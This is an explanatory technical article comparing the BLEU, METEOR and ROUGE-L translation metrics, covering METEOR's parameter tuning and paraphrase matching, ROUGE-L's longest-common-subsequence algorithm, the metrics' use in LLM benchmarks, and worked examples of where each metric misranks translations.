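METEOR's advantage over BLEU, 0.964 against 0.817, comes from seven systems, so its exact size means little. The pattern within the table is more informative. Recall alone did better than BLEU and was well ahead of precision on both sets of segments, which fits what Song and colleagues later found, that recall works better than precision on single sentences. The fragmentation penalty, METEOR's proxy for fluency, added only 0.007 and 0.004 at segment level.

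The matching stages contributed more. Banerjee and Lavie ran METEOR with different sets of stages and measured the segment-level correlation each time:

| Stages used | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Exact, Porter stem | 0.329 | 0.318 |
| Exact, Porter stem, synonym | 0.347 | 0.331 |

Replacing the Porter stemmer with dictionary forms from WordNet made almost no difference on the Arabic data (0.330) and gave a slightly worse result on the Chinese data (0.312).

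All of these segment-level correlations are low, partly because the human ratings are noisy. METEOR's correlation rose to 0.403 for Arabic and 0.365 for Chinese when the researchers used ratings that a group at the MITRE Corporation had normalized to even out differences between judges.

### Tuning the formula to human ratings

Banerjee and Lavie had chosen the constants in the formula by hand after some experiments. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, turned them into three adjustable parameters:

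Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

Penalty = γ × (chunks / m)^β

α sets the weight of recall, γ sets the largest possible penalty, and β sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as the chunks get longer. The 2005 version has α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. Lavie and Agarwal searched for the values that gave the highest correlation with 3,978 human judgements of Arabic-to-English translations, then tested them on 347 judgements from the following year.

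The best γ was 0.21 for adequacy ratings and 0.38 for fluency ratings, as one would expect if word order matters more to fluency. Correlation with the sum of the two ratings rose only from 0.570 to 0.578, and the parameters tuned to fluency predicted adequacy slightly better than those tuned to adequacy (0.619 against 0.617). The differences were statistically significant, but the exact values are not very reliable because the test set was so small.

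The same paper introduced versions for Spanish, French and German. These had stemmers, but Lavie and Agarwal found no freely available WordNet for the three languages, so they left out the synonym stage. They tuned each version on between 729 and 1,201 judgements and had no separate data to test it on.

The tuned values greatly changed the metric. The last column below gives the share of its score that a translation loses when its chunks average two words.

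| Version | α | β | γ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2005 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 6% |
| English, 2007 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 16% |
| French, 2007 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 71% |
| German, 2007 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Spanish, 2007 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 49% |
| English, 2011 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 52% |
| Universal, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 11% |

METEOR scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. *Meteor 1.5*, Denkowski's manual for the last of these releases, reports an Fmean of 0.65, a penalty of 0.51 and a final score of 0.32 for a sample English test set. With the 2005 penalty, the same chunks would give a final score of about 0.63. *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (2025) still defines METEOR with the original weighting of recall, and *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages*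 (2025) still gives the original penalty.

From 2008 METEOR's developers tuned it to rankings instead of ratings, because people agree more often on which of two translations is better than on a score for each. According to Lavie and Denkowski, the best α for matching rankings was 0.95 for English and 0.90 for German, French and Spanish, so the rankings depended almost entirely on recall. The ranking version tied for first among 13 metrics on translations into English at WMT 2008, with a correlation of 0.76, and for fourth among 19 a year later, with 0.75. In a NIST contest in 2008, another version correlated with adequacy ratings at 0.737 at segment level, against 0.687 for a variant of BLEU. At system level, at least four other metrics correlated better with adequacy ratings than either.

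### Paraphrases and function words

The three stages compare single words, so they can't match "died" with "passed away". Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Extending the METEOR Machine Translation Evaluation Metric to the Phrase Level*, added a fourth kind of match, between phrases that a table lists as paraphrases.

The new program also chooses alignments differently. The 2005 program works stage by stage and minimizes crossings, so it can miss an alignment with the same number of pairs and fewer chunks. In the scrambled cat sentence, for example, the two "the"s can be paired in two ways, one with three crossings and five chunks, the other with four crossings and three chunks. The 2005 rule picks the first. The new program considers all types of match at once, covers as many words as possible and then picks the alignment with the fewest chunks. With the 2005 constants, this would raise the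 scrambled sentence's score from 0.70 to 0.92, close to the good sentence's 0.97. The new rule is more consistent with the formula, but it makes METEOR less sensitive to scrambling here.

This version was tested on 2,245 machine-translated segments from Arabic that human editors had corrected with as few changes as possible, and the amount of editing served as the measure of quality. In absolute value, the correlation between metric scores and the amount of editing was 0.496 for BLEU, 0.574 for the older METEOR tuned to the same kind of data, and 0.600 for the new one. TERp, another metric, reached 0.627, but it had an advantage because it shares part of its method with the measure of editing. METEOR processed about 120 segments per second, compared with 3.8 for TERp.

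Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *METEOR-NEXT and the METEOR Paraphrase Tables*, built paraphrase tables for English, Czech, German, Spanish and French from translated texts. The method assumes that two phrases mean the same thing if both translate the same foreign phrase. Suppose "passed away" is translated as the German "verstarb" half of the time, and "verstarb" is translated as "died" 60% of the time. This route makes "died" a paraphrase of "passed away" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The program adds up the probabilities across all such routes and discards paraphrases whose total is below 0.01. The English table had 6.2 million phrase pairs.

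With paraphrase matching, METEOR agreed with human raters on the order of more pairs of translations in all five languages. The share of pairs rose from 61.9% to 62.9% for English, from 55.0% to 57.6% for German, and by one to two percentage points for the others. Denkowski and Lavie tuned and tested METEOR on the same data, so part of the gain may come from having more parameters to fit.

*Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) added weights for different kinds of words and matches. Function words are those that each make up at least one in a thousand words of a large collection of text, and all others are content words. The English list has 93 function words, including punctuation marks. In the English version, a content word counts three times as much as a function word, so a wrong verb lowers the score more than a wrong article. An exact match gets full credit, a synonym 0.8, and a shared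 stem or a paraphrase 0.6. But frequency is a rough guide to importance. "Not" is common enough to be a function word by this rule, so leaving it out lowers the score less than leaving out almost any noun.

On unseen data, the new version did better than its predecessor for English (Kendall's tau of 0.343 against 0.320), French and Spanish, but did worse for Czech and German.

In the manual's sample test set, METEOR matched 45,535 candidate words, of which 81% were exact matches, 15% paraphrases, 2% synonyms and 1% stems. Each word counts only once, so a word counted as a paraphrase may also have qualified as another type of match.

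The 2011 paper also tested METEOR as a training target by tuning an Urdu-to-English translation system to maximize different metrics. The results depended on METEOR's parameters. The version that best reproduced human rankings strongly favored recall, and tuning to it produced worse translations by other measures. On news text, the resulting system had a BLEU score of 19.3, against 23.7 for a system tuned to BLEU. Tuning to a METEOR version designed for tuning, which weighted precision and recall equally, gave a BLEU score of 24.9, higher than tuning to BLEU did.

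### Extending METEOR to any language

Denkowski and Lavie (2014) designed *Meteor Universal* to work without dictionaries or human ratings specific to each language. It extracts a paraphrase table and a list of function words from the parallel texts used to train a translation system. It uses a single set of parameters, tuned on 101,099 human comparisons from eight language directions. The parameters favour recall over precision, word choice over word order, and content words over function words.

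The table gives Kendall's tau at segment level. "Full" is the version built for the particular language.

| Target language | BLEU | Universal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.124 | 0.206 | 0.214 |
| German | 0.097 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| French | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.150 |
| Spanish | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| Czech | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Russian | 0.068 | 0.128 | |
| Hindi | 0.227 | 0.264 | |

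The first five languages were in the tuning data, so only Russian and Hindi are tests on languages outside that data. Tau nearly doubled for Russian, and METEOR's lead was smaller for Hindi. Even METEOR's tau of 0.206 for English means that it ranked the better of two translations first about 60% of the time, compared with about 56% for BLEU.

### Where the matching fails

Language coverage is the biggest gap. Denkowski's manual lists what the software can match:

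| Languages | Exact | Stem | Synonym | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| French, German, Spanish | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Arabic, Czech | yes | no | no | yes |
| Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hungarian, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Swedish, Turkish | yes | yes | no | no |
| All others, including Chinese and Japanese | yes | no | no | no |

For languages with no stemmer or WordNet, METEOR can match only identical words unless someone builds a paraphrase table. It still weights recall more heavily than precision and penalizes differences in word order. For these languages, users must also split the text into words themselves. Even where a stemmer exists, it handles only regular endings. The German "schlief" and "geschlafen", both past forms of "sleep", have different stems, and METEOR has no WordNet stage for German that could match them.

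In 2015, Elloumi and colleagues tried to fill the gap with synonyms from Wiktionary. Segment-level tau rose slightly for all four languages, including from 0.280 to 0.284 for French and from 0.427 to 0.435 for Russian. Some of the new matches are loose. The entry for the French "chef" lists both "leader" and "cuisinier" (cook), so a text about company bosses could get credit for mentioning cooks.

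Synonyms that are wrong in context are a problem in English too, since any shared synset is enough for a match. In *METEOR-WSD*, Apidianaki and Marie (2015) describe a case in which METEOR matched "sound" with "voice" although the sentence used a different sense. They used a program that picks the sense of each reference word and kept only the synonyms for that sense. This raised tau for four of five source languages, but by no more than 0.004, and lowered it for Czech. The program also made mistakes. It once chose the "transport" sense of "carrying" and lost a valid match with "conducting", which the paraphrase table recovered. Without paraphrases, the filtering did more harm than good for four of the five languages.

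The gains may be so small because wrong synonyms rarely match. Denkowski and Lavie make this argument about their paraphrase tables, which contain some inaccurate and context-dependent entries. A bad entry matters only if a system produces a wrong phrase that the table lists as a paraphrase of the right one. They found that the vast majority of matches in system output were valid.

Multiword expressions are harder to cover, because a phrase that isn't in the table can't match as a whole. In *Alignment-based sense selection in METEOR and the RATATOUILLE recipe*, Marie and Apidianaki (2015) looked for phrases in the reference that correspond to a single source word, such as the French "téléphone portable" for "cellphone", and took alternatives like "téléphone mobile" and "GSM" from a multilingual dictionary. Together with sense selection in all target languages, this raised average tau from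 0.316 to 0.320 for translations out of English, and from 0.338 to 0.339 for translations into it. The method discards any phrase that the dictionary doesn't list, including some good ones.

Matching on stems can also give credit for bad grammar. In a French example from Elloumi and colleagues, the reference has "il me parlait" (he used to speak to me) and the machine translation has "il me parlerait" (he would speak to me). The French stemmer cuts both verbs to "parl", so METEOR matches them despite the wrong tense.

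## How ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence

ROUGE-L scores a candidate by the longest series of words that it shares with the reference in the same order, even if other words come between them. BLEU measures word order through n-grams and METEOR through a separate penalty, whereas ROUGE-L doesn't count words that are out of order.

A subsequence of a sentence is what remains after deleting any number of its words without moving the others. "The cat on the sofa" is a subsequence of "The cat slept on the sofa", but "the sofa slept" isn't. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sentences is the longest subsequence they share. For the reference "The cat slept on the sofa" and the candidate "The cat was sleeping on the couch", the LCS is "the cat on the", which has four words.

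### Finding it with a table

A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ subsequences, so checking them all is impractical. The standard algorithm fills in a table instead, with a row for each reference word and a column for each candidate word. Each cell holds the length of the LCS of the two sentences up to that row and column.

| | the | cat | was | sleeping | on | the | couch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
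| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| slept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| the | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| sofa | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The program fills in the table row by row. If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell gets 1 plus the number diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, it gets the larger of the number above it and the number to its left. Anything outside the table counts as 0. For example, where the row "on" meets the column "on", the diagonal neighbour is 2, so the cell gets 3. The bottom right cell gives the length of the LCS, which is 4.

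This takes one step per cell, or 42 steps here. Comparing two 100-word paragraphs takes 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Two sentences can have several longest common subsequences, but ROUGE-L uses only the length, so it doesn't matter which one the program finds.

### Precision, recall and the weight β

ROUGE-L divides the length of the LCS by the length of the candidate to get precision (P), and by the length of the reference to get recall (R). It then combines them:

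F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

The weight β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. When β is 1, the two count equally, and the formula reduces to twice the length of the LCS divided by the combined length of the two sentences. For the cat sentence this is 8/13, or 0.62. METEOR's original weighting corresponds to a β of 3, which would give 0.66. As β grows, F approaches recall, which here is 4/6, or 0.67.

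β has little effect on the score when the two texts are about the same length, but a large effect when they aren't. Suppose a model produces the six-word reference exactly and then adds 14 words of commentary. With β = 1 the score is 12/26, or 0.46, while recall alone is 1. Both versions are in use. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025), which evaluates LLM translations with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, defines ROUGE-L as the length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference, and this version would not penalize the commentary.

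### Several references and several sentences

When there are several references, ROUGE-L, like METEOR, scores the candidate against each one and uses the best score. The original program also used a procedure called jackknifing. With four references, it leaves out each one in turn, finds the best score against the remaining three, and averages the four results. If the scores against the individual references are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the best score is 0.6 when the first reference is left out and 0.8 in the other three rounds, so the result is 0.75. This is meant to make the comparison between machines and people fair, since a human reference can only be scored against the other three, and jackknifing scores the machine against three at a time as well.

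ROUGE-L has a second version for longer texts, which PyPI's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the documentation of a Python package for computing ROUGE, calls rougeLsum. The ordinary version, rougeL, treats the whole text as one sequence. rougeLsum splits the text into sentences at line breaks, compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence, and counts the reference words that belong to any of the resulting subsequences. For example, if one candidate sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, the count is four.

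This affects translations of whole paragraphs. If a translator swaps two sentences, rougeL can count only one of them in full, while rougeLsum counts both, as long as each is on its own line.

### What the design rewards

Lin and Och, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, illustrate the effect of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman" and three candidates:

| Candidate | LCS | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
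|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | police the gunman | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | the gunman | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | the gunman, or police killed | 0.50 |

A version of BLEU that stops at 2-grams gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each has three matching words and one matching 2-gram. ROUGE-L scores the first higher. With ROUGE-L, the cat sentence also scores 0.62, while its scrambled version, "couch on the was the cat sleeping", scores 0.31 because its LCS has only two words.

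ROUGE-L can penalize a harmless change of order. The last candidate in the table contains every word of the reference, but in two blocks that have swapped places, and a common subsequence can include only one of them. The same happens when whole clauses are swapped. "Because it rained, we stayed home" means the same as "We stayed home because it rained", but ROUGE-L gives it 3/6, or 0.5. The sentence about world history in the section on BLEU also has its two halves swapped, but there the swap reverses cause and effect. In the candidate, the man reads the book because he is interested in history, while in the reference he is interested in history because he read the book. ROUGE-L gives this mistranslation 6/11, or 0.55, slightly more than the harmless swap, and BLEU gives it 0.74.

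ROUGE-L is also unaffected by the size of the gaps between matching words. If a seven-word candidate matches four words of a seven-word reference in order, it scores 0.57 whether the four are side by side or scattered. Lin and Och proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that favours unbroken runs. If it weights each run by the square of its length, a single run of four still scores 0.57, but four isolated matches score 0.29.

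As in BLEU, synonyms get no credit, and different forms of a word get credit only if the user turns on a stemmer. With the Porter stemmer, which METEOR also uses, "police kill the gunman" would score 1. The stemmer is optional in the Python package and off by default in another library, according to Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*. The Porter stemmer is little help for translations into languages other than English.

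Unlike BLEU, ROUGE-L needs no smoothing for single sentences, because its score is zero only if the candidate and the reference have no word in common.

### From summaries to translations

Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California designed ROUGE to evaluate summaries. Its name, short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", echoes BLEU's. Lin noted in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple human evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest for summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. The contest set β so high that only recall counted. This suited summaries of a prescribed length because a system could gain little recall by writing more.

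Lin and Franz Josef Och tested the score on translation in the same year. They used the same eight Chinese-to-English systems, and the same human ratings, as in their comparison of n-gram lengths for BLEU. The systems had translated 919 segments for a 2003 NIST evaluation. They set β to 1 and scored the translations both as they were and after lower-casing and stemming every word. The table gives the correlation between each metric's scores for the eight systems and the human ratings:

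| Metric | Adequacy | Adequacy, stemmed | Fluency | Fluency, stemmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| NIST | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GTM | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-S | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In the setting shown, GTM computes an F-score from shared words regardless of their order. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with any number of words between them.

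ROUGE-L predicted adequacy significantly better than BLEU did, but the two did not differ significantly on fluency when the original text was used. ROUGE-L's advantage on adequacy probably owes little to the longest common subsequence. BLEU restricted to single words reached 0.91 on the stemmed text, almost the same as ROUGE-L, and GTM did slightly better without considering word order. Word order mattered for fluency, where ROUGE-L reached 0.83 on the original text and GTM only 0.73.

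Lin and Och estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 919 segments, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of segments but not how they would change with other systems.

### The ORANGE test

Lin and Och also developed ORANGE, a method for testing metrics on single sentences without human ratings. It assumes that a human translation is usually better than a machine's, so a good metric should rank it near the top of a list of machine translations. They had a translation system produce 1,024 alternative English versions of each of 872 Chinese sentences, and each metric scored these and the four human references. The ORANGE score is the average rank of the references divided by the length of the list, so a lower score means a better metric.

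| Metric | Average rank of the references | ORANGE |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-S (gaps of up to four words) | 202 | 19.66% |
| ROUGE-L | 211 | 20.56% |
| BLEU, smoothed, up to 6-grams | 235 | 22.91% |
| BLEU, smoothed, up to 4-grams | 237 | 23.13% |
| NIST | 304 | 29.70% |

ROUGE-L's lead over BLEU is modest, as their ranges of uncertainty overlap. The lead held when Lin and Och repeated the test with 16,384 alternatives for each of 474 sentences (16.22% for ROUGE-L against 18.27% for BLEU, where lower is better). All the metrics did badly in absolute terms. Even ROUGE-L typically ranked about 200 outputs of one early-2000s system above the human translations.

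Some of those outputs may have been as good as the references, which would make the metrics look worse than they are. Lin and Och acknowledged this problem but expected such cases to be rare with the systems of the time. They are no longer rare with LLMs. Human raters at WMT 2025 often placed LLM translations above the professional one, so a metric that always ranked the reference first would now be wrong in many cases.

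### Why translation researchers stayed with BLEU

Despite these results, ROUGE-L never became a standard metric for translation. BLEU was already established, and researchers rarely adopted anything else. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% reported it with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% did so. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at the main conferences the survey covered.

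Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers chose BLEU to compare their results with earlier ones, and because they felt they knew what a difference of one BLEU point meant. Some reviewers also expected BLEU, and one for a 2017 conference was suspicious of a paper that reported METEOR scores without it. These reasons favored BLEU over all other metrics, but ROUGE-L was also at a disadvantage because it was known mainly as a metric for summaries.

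Sign language translation is an exception. Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026) list both ROUGE and BLEU among the field's current metrics, but question how reliably such text-based scores reflect translation quality.

### ROUGE-L in benchmarks for LLMs

ROUGE-L has returned to translation through general benchmarks, which test an LLM on many kinds of task and need metrics that can score any text against a reference answer. One is BALSAM, a collection of 78 Arabic tasks. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) initially scored its translation tasks with BLEU and all the others with rougeLsum.

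The resulting ranking put SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, far ahead of much larger ones. Three people then rated the answers of all 22 models to a sample of 254 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, and SILMA-9B came eighteenth. It had done well on the automatic scores because its answers were short. With β = 1, a correct answer of 25 words has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.08 when the reference is the single word "Paris".

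Al-Matham and colleagues then calculated how well each score correlated with the human ratings, including rougeLsum on translation, where the benchmark had used BLEU. They repeated the calculation after using an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract only the answer from each output. The same model also rated the extracted answers as an LLM judge.

| Score | Translation, full output | Translation, extracted answer | All 13 categories, full output | All 13 categories, extracted answer |
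|---|---|---|---|---|
| rougeLsum | 0.506 | 0.806 | 0.111 | 0.326 |
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.134 | 0.186 |
| LLM judge | | 0.899 | | 0.918 |

Translation was one of the better categories for both rougeLsum and BLEU. In creative writing, both metrics had negative correlations (−0.509 for rougeLsum and −0.613 for BLEU). RougeLsum's correlation was also negative for summarization (−0.393), the task ROUGE was built for. A translation has fewer acceptable versions than a story, so its wording is a better guide to its quality.

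The rise from 0.506 to 0.806 suggests that much of the error came from the text around the translation rather than the translation itself. An evaluation that scores raw LLM output partly measures how much extra text the model adds. However, the extracted figures come from only about 20 questions, and the category includes transliteration and translation between dialects as well as translation between languages.

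Extraction doesn't solve the problem of word forms. Arabic attaches the article to the noun, so overlap metrics count "book" and "the book" as different words. A candidate that uses one where the reference uses the other gets no credit for that word. Al-Matham and colleagues dropped both overlap metrics and now rank the models using only the LLM judge.

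## The same four translations under all three scores

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L often give the same translation conflicting scores, and one example sentence is enough to trace each conflict to the metrics' formulas. Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal because it was too expensive", in lower case and without a full stop, so that only its ten words count. Each of the four candidates below differs from it in one way.

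| Candidate | What differs | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the panel turned down the plan because it cost too much | wording | 9.4 | 0.37 or 0.56 | 0.48 |
| the committee rejects the proposals because it was too expensive | word forms | 46.7 | 0.9995 | 0.80 |
| the committee accepted the proposal because it was too expensive | meaning | 70.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| because it was too expensive the committee rejected the proposal | clause order | 78.6 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

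The BLEU scores use SacreBLEU's default settings and its 0 to 100 scale. METEOR uses the 2005 weights, and ROUGE-L weights precision and recall equally. The paraphrase has two METEOR scores because two programs treat its synonyms differently.

BLEU ranks the swapped clauses first, METEOR the changed word forms, and ROUGE-L the reversed meaning. A careful reader would prefer the paraphrase and the swapped clauses, which both mean the same as the reference. Next would come the changed word forms, where the tense is off and "it" no longer agrees with "proposals", and then the reversed meaning. That ordering contains five pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. BLEU and METEOR each rank two of the five correctly, and ROUGE-L ranks none correctly. These cases are deliberately hard, so the tally is not an estimate of how often the metrics fail.

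### The arithmetic

BLEU needs the four n-gram precisions. No candidate is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 throughout.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 9.4 |
| Word forms | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 46.7 |
| Reversed meaning | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 70.7 |
| Swapped clauses | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 78.6 |

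The four fractions for the translation with the reversed meaning multiply to 0.25, whose fourth root is 0.707. The paraphrase shares only one 2-gram with the reference, "because it", and nothing longer. The default smoothing in sacrebleu therefore changes its 3-gram precision from 0/9 to 1/18 and its 4-gram precision from 0/8 to 1/32. The product is then 0.0000789 and its fourth root 0.094. The paraphrase would score 0 without smoothing, 0.050 with the floor method and 0.174 with the add-one method, and it comes last in every case.

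METEOR needs the number of paired words and the number of chunks, and ROUGE-L needs only the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS):

| Candidate | Pairs | Fmean | Chunks | Penalty | METEOR | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | 0.495 | 4 | 0.256 | 0.37 | 5 | 10/21 |
| Word forms | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 8 | 16/20 |
| Reversed meaning | 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 9 | 18/20 |
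| Swapped clauses | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 5 | 10/20 |

The paraphrase's five pairs are "the" (twice), "because", "it" and "too". Precision is 5/11 and recall is 5/10, which gives an Fmean of 0.495. Only "because" and "it" are neighbours in both sentences, so the five pairs form four chunks and the penalty is 0.5 × (4/5)³, or 0.256. The score is 0.495 × (1 − 0.256), or 0.37.

### One word at a time

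The four candidates change different numbers of words, which makes the metrics hard to compare directly. It is fairer to leave the reference alone except for "rejected", and to replace that with a synonym, another form of the same verb, or its opposite:

| Change to the reference | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "declined" | 70.7 | 0.90 or 0.9995 | 0.90 |
| Word form: "rejects" | 70.7 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |
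| Opposite: "accepted" | 70.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clauses swapped, all words kept | 78.6 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L give the three replacements the same score because none of them exactly matches "rejected". METEOR scores "rejects" higher than "accepted" because the Porter stemmer reduces "rejects" and "rejected" to the same stem. Turning on the optional stemmer in ROUGE-L would raise the score for "rejects" to 1.

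BLEU also depends on the position of the changed word. "Accepted", the third word, breaks two 2-grams, three 3-grams and three 4-grams, and lowers the score by 29 points. Replacing the last word, "expensive", with "costly" breaks only one n-gram of each length and lowers the score by 12 points. METEOR and ROUGE-L are much less sensitive to position. A single unmatched word lowers ROUGE-L by the same amount anywhere in the sentence.

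In the candidate with changed word forms, "rejects" and "proposals" break four of the nine 2-grams, five of the eight 3-grams and five of the seven 4-grams, so BLEU falls to 46.7 even though eight of the ten words are right. METEOR is too lenient. It pairs all ten words and therefore ignores the wrong tense and the faulty agreement. Its score is 0.0005 short of perfect only because of a penalty that the 2005 formula applies even to an exact ten-word copy of the reference.

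*The METEOR automatic MT evaluation metric* (Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal, 2004), the main script of a later release despite its copyright date, removed that oddity with a special check for identical sentences. But the check tests only whether every word has a partner and whether the pairs form a single chunk, so the candidate with changed word forms also passes and scores exactly 1.

### Swapped clauses

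The swapped candidate contains every word of the reference, in two intact blocks of five. BLEU loses only the n-grams that span the boundary between the blocks: one 2-gram ("expensive the"), two 3-grams and three 4-grams. METEOR counts two chunks instead of one. ROUGE-L counts only one of the blocks, which is half the sentence.

METEOR's leniency here depends on its weights. The later release sets α, β and γ to 0.8, 0.83 and 0.28 for English, which lowers the score for the swapped clauses to 0.93 and for the reversed meaning to 0.83. Its French weights penalize word order changes far more, so a French sentence with the same kind of swap would score 0.55, close to ROUGE-L's 0.50.

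BLEU's leniency depends on the sentence having no capitals or punctuation. Under its default settings sacreBLEU distinguishes upper from lower case and treats punctuation marks as words. Written normally, the candidate is "Because it was too expensive, the committee rejected the proposal." Now "Because" no longer matches "because", "the committee" no longer matches "The committee", the comma is an extra word, and the full stop follows "proposal" instead of "expensive". All of these changes are correct English, and together they change the ranking:

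| Candidate | BLEU, lower case, no punctuation | BLEU, written normally |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Word forms | 46.7 | 53.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 70.7 | 74.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 78.6 | 43.7 |

The translation that reverses the meaning rises to first place, as it does under ROUGE-L, because its capital letter and full stop are in the same places as in the reference.

### The synonyms that METEOR misses

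Only METEOR has any means of recognizing a paraphrase, but it hardly helps with this one. The candidate uses "panel" for "committee", "plan" for "proposal", "turned down" for "rejected" and "cost too much" for "was too expensive", and METEOR's synonym stage matches none of these pairs.

"Panel" and "committee" share no synset. HyperDic, an online dictionary that displays WordNet's entries, groups "panel" with "jury" and "venire". The *English dictionary* at onlineordbog.dk lists "committee" as a broader term for one sense of "panel", but METEOR doesn't use that relation. Open English Wordnet, a successor to the original database, lists "program" and "design" as synonyms of "plan", but not "proposal". HyperDic's definition of "proposal" mentions a plan, but METEOR compares only groups of synonyms, not definitions.

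"Turn down" shares a synset with "reject", "refuse" and "decline", but it is a two-word entry, and METEOR misses the synonym match because it looks up "turned" and "down" separately. The paraphrase tables added in 2010 can match whole phrases, so they could match this pair if they contain it.

The only remaining possible synonym match is an accidental one between "cost" and "was". The synonym module that Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal (2004) wrote for METEOR looks up the synsets of a word's dictionary form, which for "was" is "be". One sense of "be" is "be priced at", which it shares with "cost", as in "These shoes cost $100". In the reference, however, "was" only links "it" to "too expensive". The code includes a comment that the lookup is "not entirely accurate", because it ignores whether a word is a noun or a verb.

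This one pair raises the score from 0.37 to 0.56. It fills the gap in "because it cost too", which becomes a four-word chunk. With six pairs in three chunks, Fmean is 0.594 and the penalty is 0.5 × (3/6)³, or 0.0625.

The lower figure comes from the version in Python's NLTK library. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* runs the Porter stemmer on words before the synonym stage. It then looks up synonyms for the stem of the candidate's word and checks whether any is spelled exactly like the stem of the reference's word. "Cost" has "be" among its synonyms, but the stem of "was" is "wa", so there is no match. Some good matches also fail. The stem of "declined" is "declin", which has no entry in WordNet, so NLTK gives the correct "declined" the same 0.90 as the incorrect "accepted", while the original module gives it 0.9995. The cat sentence from the earlier sections drops from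 0.97 to 0.79 because "sleeping" no longer matches "slept". The stemmer leaves "slept" unchanged, and the synonyms of "sleep" don't include it.

The later release of METEOR's own script doesn't run the synonym stage unless the user turns it on. With its default settings, the paraphrase scores 0.38.

### Why the reversed meaning beats the paraphrase

All three metrics score "accepted" far above the paraphrase: 70.7 against 9.4 for BLEU, 0.90 against at most 0.56 for METEOR, and 0.90 against 0.48 for ROUGE-L. The "accepted" candidate reverses the meaning but replaces only one word of the reference and leaves the other nine in place. The paraphrase shares only five words with the reference, four of them in separate places, and three of the five are "the", "the" and "it". None of the formulas accounts for how much a mismatch changes the meaning, so they penalize "accepted" as just one unmatched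 word.

METEOR comes closest to having the information needed to detect opposites. Its synonym module uses a WordNet interface that can also look up antonyms, as MetaCPAN's *WordNet::QueryData* documents, but the module looks up only synonyms. The formula therefore treats an antonym like any other unmatched word. Subtracting credit for antonyms might catch "accepted", but it wouldn't catch a missing "not" or a wrong number.

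### From one sentence to a test set

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, so it would be unfair to hold a 61-point error on one sentence against it.

Suppose two systems translate 100 sentences. On 99 of them, their output has the same match counts as the candidate with changed word forms. On the last, the first system produces the paraphrase and the second reverses the meaning. BLEU pools the counts, giving the first system 46.3 and the second 47.0. The better system still scores lower, but by only 0.7 points, and a slight advantage on a few other sentences would reverse the order. Smoothing no longer matters, because the pooled counts contain no zeros.

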